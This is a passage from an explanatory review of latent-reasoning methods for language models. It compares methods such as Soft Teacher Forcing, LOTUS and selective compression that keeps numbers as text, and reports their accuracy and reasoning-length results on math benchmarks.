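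Latent reasoning can therefore work even when solutions are long. Besides using lower compression, this model was several times larger than the ones Yerram and colleagues used. Its thoughts were also weighted averages of token embeddings, which stay closer to text than CODI's hidden states do.

Before reinforcement learning, the latent model was still much weaker on the hardest problems. On the 2024 AIME competition, it scored 6.7%, compared with 13.4% for written reasoning, which averaged 6,423 tokens per solution. This suggests that Latent-SFT's slight lead on the same competition in Deng, Pang and colleagues' results depended on their tighter length limit.

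Most experiments that train continuous thoughts use models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, although Kshirsagar's chess model had 14 billion. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) reports good results with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, general instructions and questions that require several facts. But its method uses a short sequence of abstract tokens, rather than continuous thoughts, to replace written reasoning.

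### Do more latent steps add more error?

*Soft Teacher Forcing* argues that latent reasoning needs compression to work at all, because the model's inputs drift further from familiar ones with every latent step. Replacing 500 tokens with 500 latent thoughts would therefore add far more error than replacing them with six.

In the paper's tests with Gemma2-2B, ordinary Coconut scored 13.6% on GSM8K and 10.1% on MATH. A version with no compression, where the model's hidden state replaces each written token, scored 21.0% and 0.9%. Written reasoning scored 44.7% and 14.4%.

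The MATH result fits the argument, but the GSM8K result is in the opposite direction. The uncompressed version also works differently in training and testing. During training, it computes all its hidden states in one pass over the correct text, but at test time it has to compute them from its own earlier states. On two multiple-choice tests it scored about 12%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so it must often have failed to give a valid answer. These results don't show that length alone caused the failure.

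The method that the paper proposes uses vectors to improve written reasoning. The model first reads the correct solution and predicts each token. For each position, the method averages the vocabulary's embeddings, weighted by the predicted probabilities, to get a vector $e_{\text{soft}}$. It then trains the model on the usual next-token loss, but with a mixture in place of each input token $x$:

$$\alpha\, e_{\text{soft}} + (1-\alpha)\, e(x).$$

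The method draws $\alpha$ at random for each training step, usually close to 0 or 1. After training, the model writes its reasoning in ordinary tokens. The training raised Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K from 44.7% to 49.3% and helped all seven models tested. The gain shrank when training generated the soft vectors one after another over more than a few passes. This is better evidence that long chains of self-generated vectors cause problems, although it comes from a model that doesn't use latent reasoning at test time.

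The trouble may depend more on the number of sequential passes than on the number of latent positions. LOTUS, which updates its 150 latent positions together in six passes, nearly matched written reasoning on a 3B Llama. *SuperThoughts* (2026) also cites errors that compound over many latent steps. It limits them by combining only two tokens at a time and training the model to predict both.

### Leaving the numbers in writing

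If most errors come from tokens that must be exact, such as numbers, a model could write those out and compress the rest. Xie and colleagues trained a small network to turn a few tokens of reasoning into one vector, and compared two ways of using it on Qwen3-4B. Compressing random groups of two to five tokens lowered accuracy on GSM-Hard from 54.7% to 17.3%. Accuracy was 51.8% when they kept all numbers as text and compressed only the words around them.

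Compressing random groups cut the reasoning to about 30% of its original length, while the rule that left numbers uncompressed kept 80% of it on GSM-Hard, so some of the 34-point difference must come from compressing less. On Llama 3.2 1B, the same rules gave 10.9% and 13.3% accuracy, compared with 13.4% for full written reasoning.

The full method learns what to compress. A small decoder drafts up to five tokens ahead, and a gate estimates how reliable each one is. The method compresses the longest reliable stretch into one vector, or writes the next token normally if no stretch is reliable. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers, with larger rewards for those that needed fewer written tokens.

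On four arithmetic tests, the latent method shortened Llama's reasoning from 62.1 to 25.9 tokens, and average accuracy fell from 56.9% to 54.1%. The token count may leave out some latent steps, because the paper calls it the explicit reasoning length. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell more, from 79.2% to 72.7% on average and from 50.2% to 35.1% on GSM-Hard. TokenSkip, which uses no latent steps and only leaves out the less informative words, did about as well on Qwen, averaging 73.5% with 40.1 tokens, compared with 33.2 tokens for the latent method.

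Xie and colleagues also added a gate to the Latent-GRPO model, so that each step could replace a different number of tokens. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 77.1%, while the average number of steps fell from 16.7 to 15.5. When they rewarded only accuracy, the model used nearly twice as many steps (29.7) but scored only 0.2 points higher (77.3%).
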